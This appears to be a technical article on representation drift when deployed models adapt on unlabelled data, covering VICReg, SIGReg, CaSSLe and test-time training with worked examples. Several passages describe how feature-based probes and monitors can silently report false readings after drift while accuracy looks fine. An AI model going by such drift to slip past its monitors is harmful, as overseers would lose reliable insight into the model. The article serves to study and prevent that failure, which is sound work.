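# Preventing representation drift when deployed models adapt on unlabelled data

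## What changes inside a model that adapts without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a machine-learning model while it is in service, using only the inputs it receives and no correct answers, to recover accuracy when conditions change. These updates also alter the model's internal features, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. Other parts of the system, and the people who supervise it, may rely on those features keeping their meaning. Representation drift is a change after which a feature no longer represents what they rely on it to represent.

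Engineers might train an image classifier for a car's forward camera on pictures from clear days. The classifier has two parts. The encoder turns a picture x into a vector of features, z = f(x), usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. The head turns that vector into one score per class, often by a single matrix multiplication, Wz, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The engineers fit both parts together on labelled pictures (the source data), so W suits the features this encoder produces from those pictures. When the car drives into fog, contrast drops and edges soften, and the encoder produces vectors unlike those the engineers used to fit W.

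A distribution shift is a difference between the source data and the inputs a model receives in use (the deployment stream). *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, distinguishes four types by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs and labels changes. In a covariate shift, such as fog, the distribution of images p(x) changes, but the right label for any given image, p(y|x), stays the same. In a label shift, the classes become more or less frequent. In a conditional shift, each class looks different, and in a concept shift, the same inputs have different correct labels. Most test-time adaptation research deals with covariate shift, so it assumes that the labels keep their meaning, but this does not guarantee that the model's features keep theirs.

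Labels are missing in use because nobody is there to provide them, for example by naming every object a car encounters, and sometimes because nobody could. *Replay-guided Test-time Adaptation for Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Operating Conditions* (2026) deals with industrial machines whose sensors stream readings all day while the true fault category cannot be observed. Engineers have labelled records from a few stable operating conditions, but then the load fluctuates or the machine switches mode.

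Developers could train a model for fog in advance, but *Tempora* (2026), a study of how long adaptation takes, points out that no training set can feasibly cover every combination of real-world shifts. They could also retrain the model on the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data together, but they would need access to the old data. Liang, He and Tan (2023) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* that privacy can prevent this in medicine. Test-time adaptation needs only the trained model and the incoming unlabelled data.

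The update itself is ordinary gradient descent with an unusual loss. At step t the system receives an input or batch x_t, computes a loss L that involves no true label, and moves the weights θ a small step of size η:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇L(x_t; θ_t)

A common choice for L treats the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label, as the true label. Entropy minimisation, a related loss, pushes predictions towards greater confidence. Neither loss has a term for what any feature means. Liang and colleagues call pseudo-labels inevitably inaccurate under shift and describe three remedies: cleaning the labels, filtering out doubtful ones, or choosing a loss that tolerates errors. If the classifier mistakes a lorry in fog for a bus, an unfiltered update makes it more confident in that mistake.

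The gains in accuracy can still be large. The usual benchmark is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to test photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather and lighting effects such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, collects results at the highest severity. ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassifies 82.0% of the images when frozen. With RMT, a method in which a slowly changing copy of the model supplies the training targets, the error falls to 54.8%.

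Their fog results are more mixed. On CIFAR-10-C, a smaller benchmark with ten classes and the same corruptions, the frozen model misclassifies 26.0% of the foggy images, against 18.6% with Tent, an entropy-minimisation method, and 10.3% with RMT. On photographs of real foggy streets, where a different network labels every pixel, the frozen model scores 69.2 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the true regions. The best method raises this to 74.2, but Tent lowers it to 67.8. Maharana and colleagues attribute Tent's lower score to the network's architecture, because Tent works through batch-normalisation layers (layers that rescale features by the average and spread of the current batch) and the street-scene network has none.

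### Three kinds of drift

All of those figures measure outputs. An update can damage the features inside the model in three ways, some of which are much easier to detect from accuracy than others.

The crudest change is collapse, in which the encoder starts producing nearly the same vector for every input, so the head gives the same answer for a car, a cyclist and an empty road. In partial collapse, different features become copies of one another, and a vector of a thousand numbers holds only a handful of independent quantities. Label-free losses make collapse more likely because a model can fully satisfy a loss that rewards confidence by giving the same confident answer to every input. VICReg, a training objective from self-supervised learning, includes terms meant to prevent both forms.

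In displacement, the features keep their information but move, while the head does not change. Suppose a toy encoder has two features, the first high for wheels and the second high for legs, and the head outputs "vehicle" when the first exceeds the second and "pedestrian" otherwise. If an update swaps the features, the head mislabels every vehicle and pedestrian, although z still contains the same information about the scene. A clean swap is unlikely in practice, but a partial one can happen whenever an update changes only the encoder. Test-time training, as Xiao and Snoek describe it, makes this kind of update by tuning the encoder on an auxiliary task and leaving the main head unchanged.

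Reassignment is harder to see. A feature still varies from input to input, and may still be useful, but it now tracks a different property. Suppose one feature in the car's encoder responds to the outline of a vehicle, and in fog it detects 90 vehicles out of 100. Drivers switch on their lamps in fog, so 97 of the 100 vehicles have lit lamps, and nothing else on the road does. An update that turns the outline feature into a lamp feature raises detections from 90 to 97, which is a success by the usual measure. But the model now misses the three unlit vehicles, one of which may have broken down in the lane ahead, and it will fail on the next clear afternoon, when the lamps are off.

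Representation drift can leave accuracy unchanged because accuracy measures the encoder and head together on a single task, and many different encoders can produce the same predictions on that task. For example, the linear head of a ResNet-50 maps 2,048 features to 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any score. An update could rearrange the features along those directions without changing any prediction.

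That is harmless to someone who only wants the predictions, but not to people who monitor the model through its features, for instance with a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from them. Suppose the car's engineers use the outline feature to judge visibility, and the car slows down when outlines fade. After the reassignment, lamps glowing through thick fog activate the feature, so the monitor reports good visibility and the car keeps its speed. This produces no error message, and the accuracy figures have just improved.

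### When a change of features does no harm

It would be wrong to count every change in the features as damage. The numbers in z have no meaning apart from the things that read them. Let the update multiply every feature vector by an invertible matrix A, so that z′ = Az, and let the engineers replace the head W by W′ = WA⁻¹. Then

W′z′ = WA⁻¹Az = Wz

and every score is what it was before. The swap of wheels and legs is a case of this, with A exchanging the two coordinates: exchange the two columns of W as well and the classifier works perfectly.

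The same holds for every other component that reads the features. A linear probe with weights p has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀp, and a stored average of the features, μ, has to become Aμ. If all of these components change to match the encoder, the update is just a change of coordinates. If the head changes and the probe does not, the predictions stay right while the probe labels legs as wheels. In test-time adaptation, these components usually don't change with the encoder. Many methods freeze the head on purpose, and a probe stays the same until somebody refits it, which requires the missing labels for examples from the new conditions.

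The distance a feature vector has moved is a poor measure of harm. Rotating the whole space moves vectors a long way but loses no information, so a refitted reader recovers everything. The shift from outlines to lamps might take only a small change in the weights, but a refitted reader can then recover the outline only if some other part of the vector still carries it.

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong described an early, more general version of this worry, which he called "model splintering". In *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, he uses "model" to mean any imperfect description of the world in terms of some set of features. The problem arises when people state a goal or safety rule in those features, and then they or the AI move to a new description in which the old features no longer refer to one definite thing. This undermines the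 rule or leaves it undefined. One of his examples is a robot that sorts two invented kinds of object, "bleggs" and "rubes", and meets items that fit neither category well. He thought the robot needs a way to handle the ambiguous objects it actually meets rather than a perfect definition, and that meeting such objects is a good time for a system to act cautiously or ask a human.

Armstrong's account is conceptual, with no measurements on neural networks, but it covers two distinct situations. In fog, a frozen classifier computes its features exactly as before, but those features no longer fit the world. If the classifier updates itself, the way it computes them changes too. People use test-time adaptation in the hope that this second change will compensate for the first.

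### The settings

Results in this field depend heavily on the information available for the update, and two methods that use the same name for their goal may solve quite different problems.

Adaptation depends first on how much data the model has. A single input carries no risk of mixing conditions, but it gives the model very little to learn from, and the model cannot benefit from the thousand foggy pictures before it. A batch lets the model estimate averages and spreads, provided that all of it comes from the same conditions. If half the pictures show fog and half show a tunnel, the average fits neither. In a stream, each batch arrives once, in order, and the model keeps what it learned from earlier batches. Liang and colleagues also include the case where the whole unlabelled data set is available and the model can go through it many times before predicting anything, which is closer to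 retraining than to adapting on the road.

Systems also differ in whether they keep the updated weights. If a system restores the original weights after every input or batch, a bad update affects only one set of predictions. If it keeps the updated weights, gains accumulate but so do errors, because a model that has drifted produces worse pseudo-labels, which are used for the next update. In the demanding version that Maharana and colleagues survey, the model starts from its source weights and adapts to one corruption after another, with no reset and no signal that the conditions have changed. Most of the evidence on long-term drift comes from this setting. A method that looks stable when its weights are reset after each batch has not been tested under these conditions.

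Finally, methods differ in how much access they have to the source data during adaptation. Some keep a small sample of it, or stored statistics of the features it produced. Others have only the trained weights, so, as the same survey points out, the model's initial state has to serve as the anchor, the fixed reference that limits how far the updates can go. Whether the anchor constrains the weights, the feature statistics or the outputs affects what can still change. Test-time training requires more than these methods, because engineers have to build the auxiliary task into the original training.

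### Use in practice

Maharana and colleagues count 217 publications on continual updating without labels in 2025, up from 19 in 2022. Documented use is much rarer. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that deployed AI models learn "essentially nothing", and that human experts rebuild them with new data when the environment changes. This is a general judgement rather than a count of products, but it fits what is known about chatbots. For example, praising a model in a chat does not change its weights, according to Transformer's journalistic account *Teaching AI to learn*. Researchers have updated language models without labels in the laboratory. One method, TTRL, uses the majority answer among several attempts as the reward, though researchers have tested it on only one fixed kind of task at a time.

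*Caravan*, by Kralik, Zhao and colleagues, says that the computation for updates makes adaptation impractical where answers must come quickly, and proposes running it in the background on the same processor while the model keeps making predictions. Even a one-second delay matters in a car at 60 miles an hour, which travels nearly 30 metres in that time. Many commercial models are also difficult to adapt because their interfaces expose only inputs and outputs. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), recommends combining adaptation with risk monitoring, because an adapted model can still degrade so far that it has to be taken offline and retrained.

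None of these works gives a first-hand account of a deployed product that updates its own weights on unlabelled inputs. Company and regulatory records may contain such cases, but in 2026 the public research record contains little beyond benchmarks and prototypes. Almost all the evidence on drift therefore comes from experiments in which the researchers have the true labels but withhold them from the adapting model.

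## VICReg: what its three terms hold fixed and what they leave free

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled data, using a task built from the data itself. In one common task, the system makes two altered copies of a picture, called views, and the encoder learns to give both the same features. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every picture does this perfectly, so a loss that measures only agreement between views leads to collapse. VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation) adds two terms that penalise collapse. Researchers developed it for training encoders from scratch, but it needs no labels, so engineers could also use it to update an encoder on a deployment stream. Whether it would then protect the head and the probes depends on what the terms measure.

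### The loss

*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) takes a batch of n images and makes two views of each by random cropping, flipping, blurring and changes to colour, brightness and contrast. The encoder turns each view into features z, and an extra network, the expander, turns those features into an embedding e = h(z), a vector of d numbers. The loss acts on the embeddings, not on the features that a head would read. E denotes the embeddings of the first views and E′ those of the second.

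The invariance term is the mean squared distance between the two embeddings of each picture:

s(E, E′) = (1/n) Σ_i ‖e_i − e′_i‖²

The variance term penalises any dimension that varies too little across the batch:

v(E) = (1/d) Σ_j max(0, 1 − √(Var(e^j) + 0.0001))

Here Var(e^j) is the variance of dimension j. The term is a hinge, so it shrinks as the standard deviation rises towards 1 and is zero at 1 and above.

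The covariance term penalises dimensions that vary together:

c(E) = (1/d) Σ_{j≠k} [C(E)_{jk}]²

C(E) is the covariance matrix of the embeddings over the batch, and the sum runs over its off-diagonal entries. Two dimensions that are copies of each other have a large covariance, so this term works against partial collapse. The complete loss, with the coefficients that Bardes and colleagues chose for ImageNet, is

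ℓ = 25 s(E, E′) + 25 [v(E) + v(E′)] + [c(E) + c(E′)]

The variance term uses the standard deviation rather than the variance because the gradient of the variance is proportional to each point's distance from the mean. That gradient shrinks as the points come together, which is when the encoder most needs correcting. Taking the square root divides the gradient by the standard deviation, which cancels most of this shrinkage.

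Bardes and colleagues tested the terms by removing them one at a time. After 100 passes through ImageNet with the full loss, a linear classifier fitted to the features was right 68.6% of the time. Removing the covariance term lowered this to 57.5%. Without the variance term, the encoder collapsed and gave every image the same vector, even with the covariance term in place, because a constant vector has no covariance to penalise. Training also collapsed when all three coefficients were set to 1. After 1,000 passes with the full loss, accuracy reached 73.2%, compared with 76.5% for the same network trained with labels.

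VICReg computes all three terms from the current batch. The invariance term compares two views encoded by the same weights, or by two networks trained at the same time. The variance term compares a standard deviation with 1, and the covariance term compares covariances with 0. None of the terms refers to an earlier version of the encoder or to the source data. Methods that match stored statistics of the training features add such a reference.

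### Four inputs and a frozen head

For example, suppose the expander is the identity, so e = z, and four inputs have the features (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The two views of each input have the same features. A frozen head outputs the sign of the first feature, which is the correct label.

The invariance term is 0 because the views agree. Each feature has a standard deviation of at least 1, so the variance term is 0. The products of the two features are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to zero, so the covariance term is 0. The total loss is 0 and the accuracy is 100%.

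Suppose an update collapses all four inputs to (0, 0). The standard deviation, with its small constant, is √0.0001 = 0.01, so the variance term is 0.99 for each view. Multiplying by 25 and adding the two views gives a loss of 49.5. VICReg penalises this change heavily, as intended.

Adding (3, 0) to every point instead makes the first feature 4 or 2, always positive, so the head gives the same answer for every input. Its accuracy is 50%, but the loss is still 0 because neither the distances between views nor the spreads have changed. Swapping the two features also leaves the loss at 0, but the head then uses a feature unrelated to the label. Flipping the sign of the first feature leaves the loss at 0 too, and makes every answer wrong.

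In all three cases a refitted head would recover full accuracy, so these are displacements. The loss also permits reassignment. The encoder could swap the vectors of two inputs, so that the input that used to give (1, 1) now gives (−1, 1) and vice versa. The batch still contains the same four points, so the loss is still 0. But the first feature is now positive exactly when the two original features had opposite signs. A straight line can no longer separate the two labels, and the best refitted linear head classifies only three of the four inputs correctly.

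| Change to the features | VICReg loss | Frozen head | Best refitted linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Collapse to (0, 0) | 49.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Add (3, 0) to every point | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Swap the two features | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Flip the sign of the first | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Exchange the vectors of two inputs | 0 | 50% | 75% |

The exchange is harder to produce in a real network than in a table. Similar pictures share weights and often have similar views, so an encoder can't easily reassign one without affecting its neighbours. This resistance comes from the network and the choice of views, not from the variance and covariance terms.

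### The symmetries

The shift, the swap and the flip belong to a larger family. Let every embedding, in both views, change from e to Qe + b, where b is a fixed vector and Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, a reflection or both. For each picture,

‖(Qe_i + b) − (Qe′_i + b)‖ = ‖Q(e_i − e′_i)‖ = ‖e_i − e′_i‖

so the invariance term never changes. The other two terms depend only on the covariance matrix, which becomes QCQᵀ. The vector b has dropped out, so VICReg leaves translation entirely free.

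If Q is a permutation, QCQᵀ contains the same variances and covariances as C in a different order. If Q changes signs, only the signs of some covariances change, and the loss squares the covariances. The loss is therefore identical for every ordering of the dimensions and every choice of signs. With two features there are eight such arrangements, and the frozen head in the example is fully accurate in only two of them. With 2,048 features, a given feature keeps its position and sign in one of every 4,096 arrangements.

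A general rotation Q mixes the dimensions, and its effect on the loss depends on their variances. If the covariance matrix is isotropic, C = σ²I, then QCQᵀ = σ²I and no rotation changes the variance or covariance term. If one dimension has variance 4 and the other 1, with no covariance, a rotation by 45 degrees gives both a variance of 2.5 and creates a covariance of 1.5, which raises the covariance term from 0 to 2.25. Unequal variances therefore hold the axes in place, up to order and sign.

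In the four-point example the spreads are equal, so the encoder can move continuously from 100% accuracy to 0% without raising the loss. The head classifies every input correctly up to 45 degrees of rotation, half of them between 45 and 135 degrees, and none beyond that. At 44 degrees accuracy is still perfect, but the nearest points are only 0.02 from the decision boundary, down from 1 at the start. Someone monitoring only accuracy would not notice the drift until the rotation passed 45 degrees.

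A real expander gives the features further freedom. If an update multiplies the features by an invertible matrix, the expander's first layer can compensate for the change, just as a refitted head could, and every embedding stays the same, whatever the features' covariance. But Bardes and colleagues discard the expander after training, which removes that compensation. They find that decorrelating the embeddings tends to decorrelate the features too. This limits redundancy among the features but doesn't determine which feature carries which property.

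### What later versions change

Several groups have since altered the two anti-collapse terms, mostly to obtain more informative features. *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues, 2024) applies them to supervised training. Its method, VCReg, drops the invariance term and applies the variance and covariance terms after each block of the network, treating every position in the image as a separate sample. The labels remove much of the freedom just described, because if two features swapped and the head did not change to match, the classification loss would rise immediately. Test-time adaptation methods lack this check, including SAR², which decorrelates features while the model adapts.

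VCReg helps an encoder trained on one kind of image work on others. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and then fitted new linear classifiers for eight other datasets. VCReg raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 62.3% to 68.0%, and its accuracy at identifying aircraft models from 54.8% to 70.5%. The gains were about one percentage point with two more recent architectures. Because the classifiers were new, these figures measure how much useful information the features contain, but not whether the features stayed in the positions an older classifier was trained on.

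Other researchers have made the target stricter, because variance and covariance describe only part of a distribution. In *LeJEPA* (2025), Balestriero and LeCun argue that degenerate features can satisfy existing safeguards against collapse. *Radial-VCReg* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of points scattered along the two strokes of an X. Each coordinate has variance 1 and the covariance is zero, so the points satisfy the variance and covariance terms. Yet the coordinates depend on each other, because points appear only near the diagonals. When Kuang and colleagues applied the two terms directly to such points, the points did not move.

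Balestriero and LeCun replace both terms with SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards a standard normal distribution in every direction. It draws random directions u, projects each embedding e in the batch onto them, and compares the distribution of the values u·e with a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if every projection matches, the whole distribution is N(0, I), which is centred at zero, with equal spread in all directions and no dependence between dimensions. In practice, SIGReg can test only a sample of directions. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026), which applies the method to chemistry, averages over 1,024 of them.

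Under SIGReg, adding (3, 0) to every point in the example raises the loss because it moves the mean away from zero. Stretching a feature also raises the loss, whereas VICReg's one-sided hinge allows stretching without raising the loss when the views agree exactly and the covariances are zero. But SIGReg leaves rotations freer than VICReg does, because VICReg's covariance term can hold axes in place when the variances differ. Projecting a rotated point Qe onto a direction u gives u·(Qe) = (Qᵀu)·e, and if u is a uniformly random direction, so is Qᵀu. SIGReg's expected loss is therefore the same after any rotation, including swaps and flips, for any batch, even one whose spreads are unequal.

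Balestriero and LeCun's argument for equal spreads also concerns heads fitted later, specifically a linear head fitted by least squares to labels not yet known. In the simplest case, the uncertainty of its coefficients is proportional to Σ_k 1/λ_k, where λ_k is the variance of the features along their k-th principal direction. For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when all the λ_k are equal. For example, variances of 1 and 1 give 2, while 1.9 and 0.1 give about 10.5. Equal variances help a head fitted later whichever way the axes point. The proof does not apply to a frozen head, whose weights are already tied to particular axes.

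Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that the features don't reach the isotropic Gaussian target. They find that SIGReg is too weak in practice to enforce it, and that agreement between views works against it by making the length of a feature vector depend on its direction. In an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent. They propose a version that constrains the two separately, which gains 1.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet. Even if the trained features have unequal spreads, their axes still aren't fixed, because rotating the features changes neither SIGReg nor the squared distance between views.

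Radial-VCReg, by Kuang and colleagues, keeps VICReg's terms and adds one that pushes the lengths of the embeddings towards a chi distribution. The lengths of samples from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions follow this distribution, and the samples lie close to a sphere of radius √d, about 22.6 for d = 512. In the four-point example, a shift by (3, 0) changes the lengths from √2 to √17 and √5, so the added term changes too. Rotations, swaps and flips don't affect it because they leave the lengths unchanged. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.0% with a 512-dimensional embedding, but the difference was about a quarter of a point with 2,048 dimensions. These tests did not involve distribution shift.

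*VISReg* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) splits the target into three terms. The scale term, (1 − σ)² for each dimension, penalises a standard deviation above 1 as well as below it. The shape term sorts the values along random directions and compares them with the sorted values that a normal distribution would give. The centre term is the squared length of the mean, so adding (3, 0) in the example gives a penalty of 9. These terms still don't penalise swaps or flips. Wu and colleagues also found that SIGReg's gradient fades as embeddings collapse, while VISReg's stays strong, which would matter for a deployed encoder that had already begun to collapse.

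Wu and colleagues provide the broadest results on unfamiliar data. They trained encoders on ImageNet and fitted linear classifiers on six datasets very different from it: textures, galaxies, aerial photographs and three kinds of medical image. VISReg averaged 70.2% on these, against 69.6% for DINO, an established self-supervised method, with the same architecture. On ImageNet itself, DINO scored 78.2% and VISReg 75.7%. VISReg's 0.6-point advantage on the other datasets is small, and DINO was ahead on two of the six.

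The VISReg researchers compare their method directly with VICReg only on encoders trained from scratch on difficult data. On 17,736 galaxy images, VISReg reached 80.8% at its best setting, SIGReg 80.5% and VICReg 79.9%. On a version of ImageNet where some classes are rare, VICReg reached 33.1%, SIGReg 32.0% and VISReg 32.1% at its default setting, rising to 35.1% when the researchers gave its shape term more weight. Training on the galaxy images avoids the shift rather than making the encoder robust to it. Balestriero and LeCun also recommend this approach, reporting that LeJEPA trained on galaxy images outperforms models trained on far larger collections of everyday photographs. It requires images from the new setting in advance, which an observatory with an archive has but a car that has just entered fog does not.

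### Whether the permitted drift happens

One defence of VICReg is that a loss can permit a change without causing it. Training on the stream would start from a good solution, and if the loss there is close to zero, so is its gradient, and the weights hardly move. Even where the gradient is larger, it has no component along a free direction, because moving along that direction doesn't change the loss. For translation, the derivatives of the loss with respect to all the embeddings sum to zero, so the loss doesn't push the mean in any direction.

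That reply is fair for a single set of embeddings, but gradient descent changes weights, and each weight affects many inputs and features. A step that restores the spread of one feature can therefore shift the mean of another. No term pulls the mean back, so these shifts can accumulate over a long stream. The encoder also may not start near the minimum of VICReg's loss, because an encoder trained on labels has never minimised it. Fog lowers contrast, which may reduce the spread of the embeddings and activate the variance term just when the features are least reliable.

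*On the Geometry of Forgetting in Continual Self-Supervised Learning*, by Chakravarthy at Brown University, measured some of this drift. The study divides CIFAR-100 into five tasks of 20 classes and trains a ResNet-18 on one task after another, with no access to pictures from earlier tasks. It compares VICReg with two other self-supervised methods. Barlow Twins pushes the correlation matrix between the two views towards the identity matrix, and SimCLR, a contrastive method, pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart.

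Chakravarthy splits the variation of the features into variation between views of one picture and variation between the average vectors of different pictures. Chakravarthy calls the second "inter-class", but the calculation uses no class labels. For Barlow Twins, the ratio of between-picture to within-picture variation fell from about 0.24 after the first task to 0.16 after the last. VICReg's ratio fell more steeply at first and then partly recovered. The features preserved agreement between views better than separation between pictures.

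The abstract extends this conclusion to all three methods, but SimCLR's ratio rose from about 0.36 to 0.45. Chakravarthy attributes this to the contrastive loss, which explicitly separates pictures. VICReg's variance term also requires some spread in the embeddings, but the study measures the 512 features underneath, which the term affects only indirectly.

A second measurement tracks the directions that hold 95% of the variation among pictures from the first task. In all three methods, these directions moved further from their original position with each new task, so the encoder's features drifted while training continued to minimise the same loss. For VICReg, the projection of the gradients onto between-picture variation was about 5.3 at the first change of task and 1.2 at the last, while their projection onto within-picture variation stayed below 0.8. The premise that the gradient stays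 close to zero therefore fails when new classes appear in the stream.

New classes are a harsher change than fog, so we can't tell from these results how far VICReg would drift on foggy pictures of familiar objects. The drift measurements compare directions of variation, so they miss any shift of the mean and any swap of two features within the same set of directions. Accuracy doesn't reveal this missed drift either, because Chakravarthy fits a new linear classifier after each task, using labels for every class so far. Mixing stored pictures from earlier tasks into training raised that accuracy by only two to three points. The study's results section reports that those pictures also reduced the movement of the first task's directions, but its conclusion reports no reduction.

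Contrastive training can also drift when it takes its targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. *Resilient Contrastive Pre-training under Non-Stationary Drift*, by Yang, Lu and colleagues, examines this setup, in which the copy, called the teacher, has weights that are a running average of the encoder's weights during training. A typical setting keeps 99.9% of the teacher's old weights at each step, so weights from 693 steps ago still have half their original influence. This averaging steadies training when the data stay the same. Yang and colleagues argue that when class frequencies change, the teacher keeps supplying targets suited to the earlier mixture, and that the error feeds back into the encoder.

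Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of the features that MoCo v3, a contrastive method with such a teacher, learned from an ImageNet subset with a few common classes and many rare ones. The rare classes are squeezed into one small region, and the common classes take up most of the map. When the training data is balanced, the classes are spread evenly. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the unbalanced set contains few pictures of the rare classes, and scarcity alone could merge them. Two-dimensional maps like this also distort distances.

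Yang and colleagues adjust the contrastive loss to offset the bias towards common classes. With a linear classifier on frozen features, accuracy rose from 27.1% for MoCo v3 to 32.8% with the adjusted loss. On the rarest classes, it rose from 0.0% to only 7.9%.

### A frozen copy of the encoder as the reference

The continual methods so far lack a fixed record of what the features used to be. CaSSLe, from Fini, Turrisi da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners*, supplies one. When a new task begins, the system copies the encoder and freezes the copy. Each new picture passes through both networks, giving a current vector z and an old vector z̄. A small extra network, the predictor g, learns to calculate the old vector from the current one. The loss for two views A and B is

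L = L_SSL(z^A, z^B) + L_SSL(g(z^A), z̄^A)

where L_SSL is the loss of whichever self-supervised method is in use. With VICReg, the added part is the squared distance between g(z^A) and z̄^A. (In CaSSLe, z includes the output of a projection network that plays the same role as VICReg's expander.)

If g reproduces the old vectors perfectly, the current ones must contain at least as much information. CaSSLe therefore holds information fixed relative to the old encoder and deliberately leaves the coordinates free. In the four-point example, swapping the features does not increase the loss, because g can swap them back. It can also undo the flip, the shift and, if g is nonlinear, the exchange of two inputs. But g cannot undo collapse, because the best it can do from a constant vector is predict the average of the old vectors, which leaves a mean squared error of 2.

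A plain penalty on the distance between old and new features would also keep the coordinates fixed. In the example, the penalty would be 9 for the shift and 4 each for the swap and the flip. But it would be only 2 for collapse, the most destructive of these changes, so it could not replace the variance term. It would also discourage useful changes. Fini and colleagues reject such a penalty because forcing the features to stay the same may prevent the encoder from learning new concepts. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), which uses CaSSLe with Barlow Twins, explains the predictor in the same way: it connects the two feature spaces, so the encoder can adapt without being rigidly tied to its earlier version.

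Fini and colleagues tested CaSSLe with six self-supervised methods and found that it improved on ordinary continued training and on several techniques borrowed from supervised learning. The training streams introduced new classes, new pictures from the same classes, or the same classes in a different visual style. Supervised training kept a sizeable advantage when the style changed, which is the case most like a car entering fog. Unlike a car driving into fog, the system also received a signal whenever the task changed, so it could make a new frozen copy then.

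Fini and colleagues again measure success by fitting a new linear classifier, which they say gains little from stable features. This measure is reasonable for their purpose, which is to learn features that many later tasks can reuse. However, a deployed system with a frozen head and several probes needs stable features.

The predictor might still help such a system by translating new features into old ones. An engineer could train a similar network on the features that the head takes as input, then pass its output to the old head and probes in place of the new features. Fini and colleagues do not test this use. CaSSLe trains the predictor only on pictures from the current task, so a network trained the same way during a week of fog could be accurate for foggy pictures but wrong on the first clear day.

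## Test-time training and matching the statistics of the training features

Test-time training updates a deployed encoder with a self-supervised task that the encoder also learned during its original training. The task is therefore already connected to the main one, whereas VICReg's loss would not be if engineers added it only after deployment. This connection doesn't prevent individual features from changing, so later methods compare the deployed features with a reference from before deployment, such as the average and covariance of the training features, the weights of the frozen head, or the hidden states of a frozen copy of the network.

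### One encoder with two heads

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) splits a network into a shared encoder and two heads. The main head predicts the picture's class. The auxiliary head predicts whether the picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which requires no human labels because the system applies the rotation itself.

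Engineers first train all three parts together on the labelled source data, minimising

(1/n) Σ_i [ l_m(x_i, y_i; θ_e, θ_m) + l_s(x_i; θ_e, θ_s) ]

Here l_m is the classification loss, l_s is the rotation loss, and θ_e, θ_m and θ_s are the weights of the encoder, the main head and the auxiliary head.

Once deployed, the system has no label y, so it can't compute l_m. It can still compute l_s, because the label for that loss is the rotation the system itself applied to the picture. It makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the incoming picture and updates the encoder by gradient descent on l_s alone. It then classifies the picture with the updated encoder and the unchanged main head. The standard version takes ten steps on each picture, then restores the original weights. The online version takes one step and keeps the new weights for the next picture.

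To tell which way up a foggy street scene is, an encoder has to find things like the road and the outlines of vehicles. An update that makes it better at this in fog may also restore the features the main head needs.

On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the online version more than tripled accuracy for many of the corruptions, and accuracy was still rising after 50,000 pictures. The method did little harm to accuracy on ordinary pictures. On the uncorrupted CIFAR-10 test set, a network trained only to recognise objects had an error of 8.9%. Joint training with the rotation task lowered this to 8.1%, and test-time training lowered it by another 0.2 percentage points.

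Sun and colleagues also compared the online version with a method that trains one encoder on the source data and the whole unlabelled test set together. The online version had lower error on 13 of 15 corruptions, although it received the test images one at a time. They argue that the joint method must find features that suit both the source and test data, while the online version can forget the features it used for the source data. They conclude that in their setting "forgetting is not harmful" and might even be useful.

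That conclusion is reasonable for a classifier scored only on the current corruption, but for a probe fitted to clear-day features, the same forgetting is representation drift. Sun and colleagues saw no trend in accuracy over 50,000 updates, but they used only uncorrupted pictures, so their result doesn't show whether an encoder that had adapted to fog would still work on the next clear day.

### When the auxiliary update helps

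Sun and colleagues explain the method's successes with a small linear model. The encoder is a matrix A, so the features are z = Ax. The main head outputs v·z and the auxiliary head outputs w·z, each with a squared-error loss. If y_s is the correct auxiliary answer, one gradient step on the auxiliary loss changes the features to

z′ = z + η (y_s − w·z) ‖x‖² w

The features always move along w, the auxiliary head's weight vector. The main output changes by η (y_s − w·z) ‖x‖² (v·w), which improves it only if this change has the same sign as the main head's error.

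For example, let z = (0.4, 0.6), v = (1, 0), ‖x‖ = 1 and η = 0.5, and let the correct auxiliary and main outputs both be 1. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the step raises the auxiliary output from 0.72 to 0.86 and the main output from 0.40 to 0.48. With w = (−0.6, 0.8), the auxiliary output rises much more, from 0.24 to 0.62, so someone who could see only the auxiliary loss would prefer this update. However, the main output falls from 0.40 to 0.17.

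The general condition is that the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared weights point in similar directions, meaning that their inner product is positive. Sun and colleagues prove this for a convex main loss whose gradient changes at a rate of at most β. If neither gradient is longer than G, then

l_m(θ − η∇l_s) ≤ l_m(θ) − η⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩ + (β/2) η²G²

When the inner product is positive and η is small enough, the second term outweighs the third and the main loss falls.

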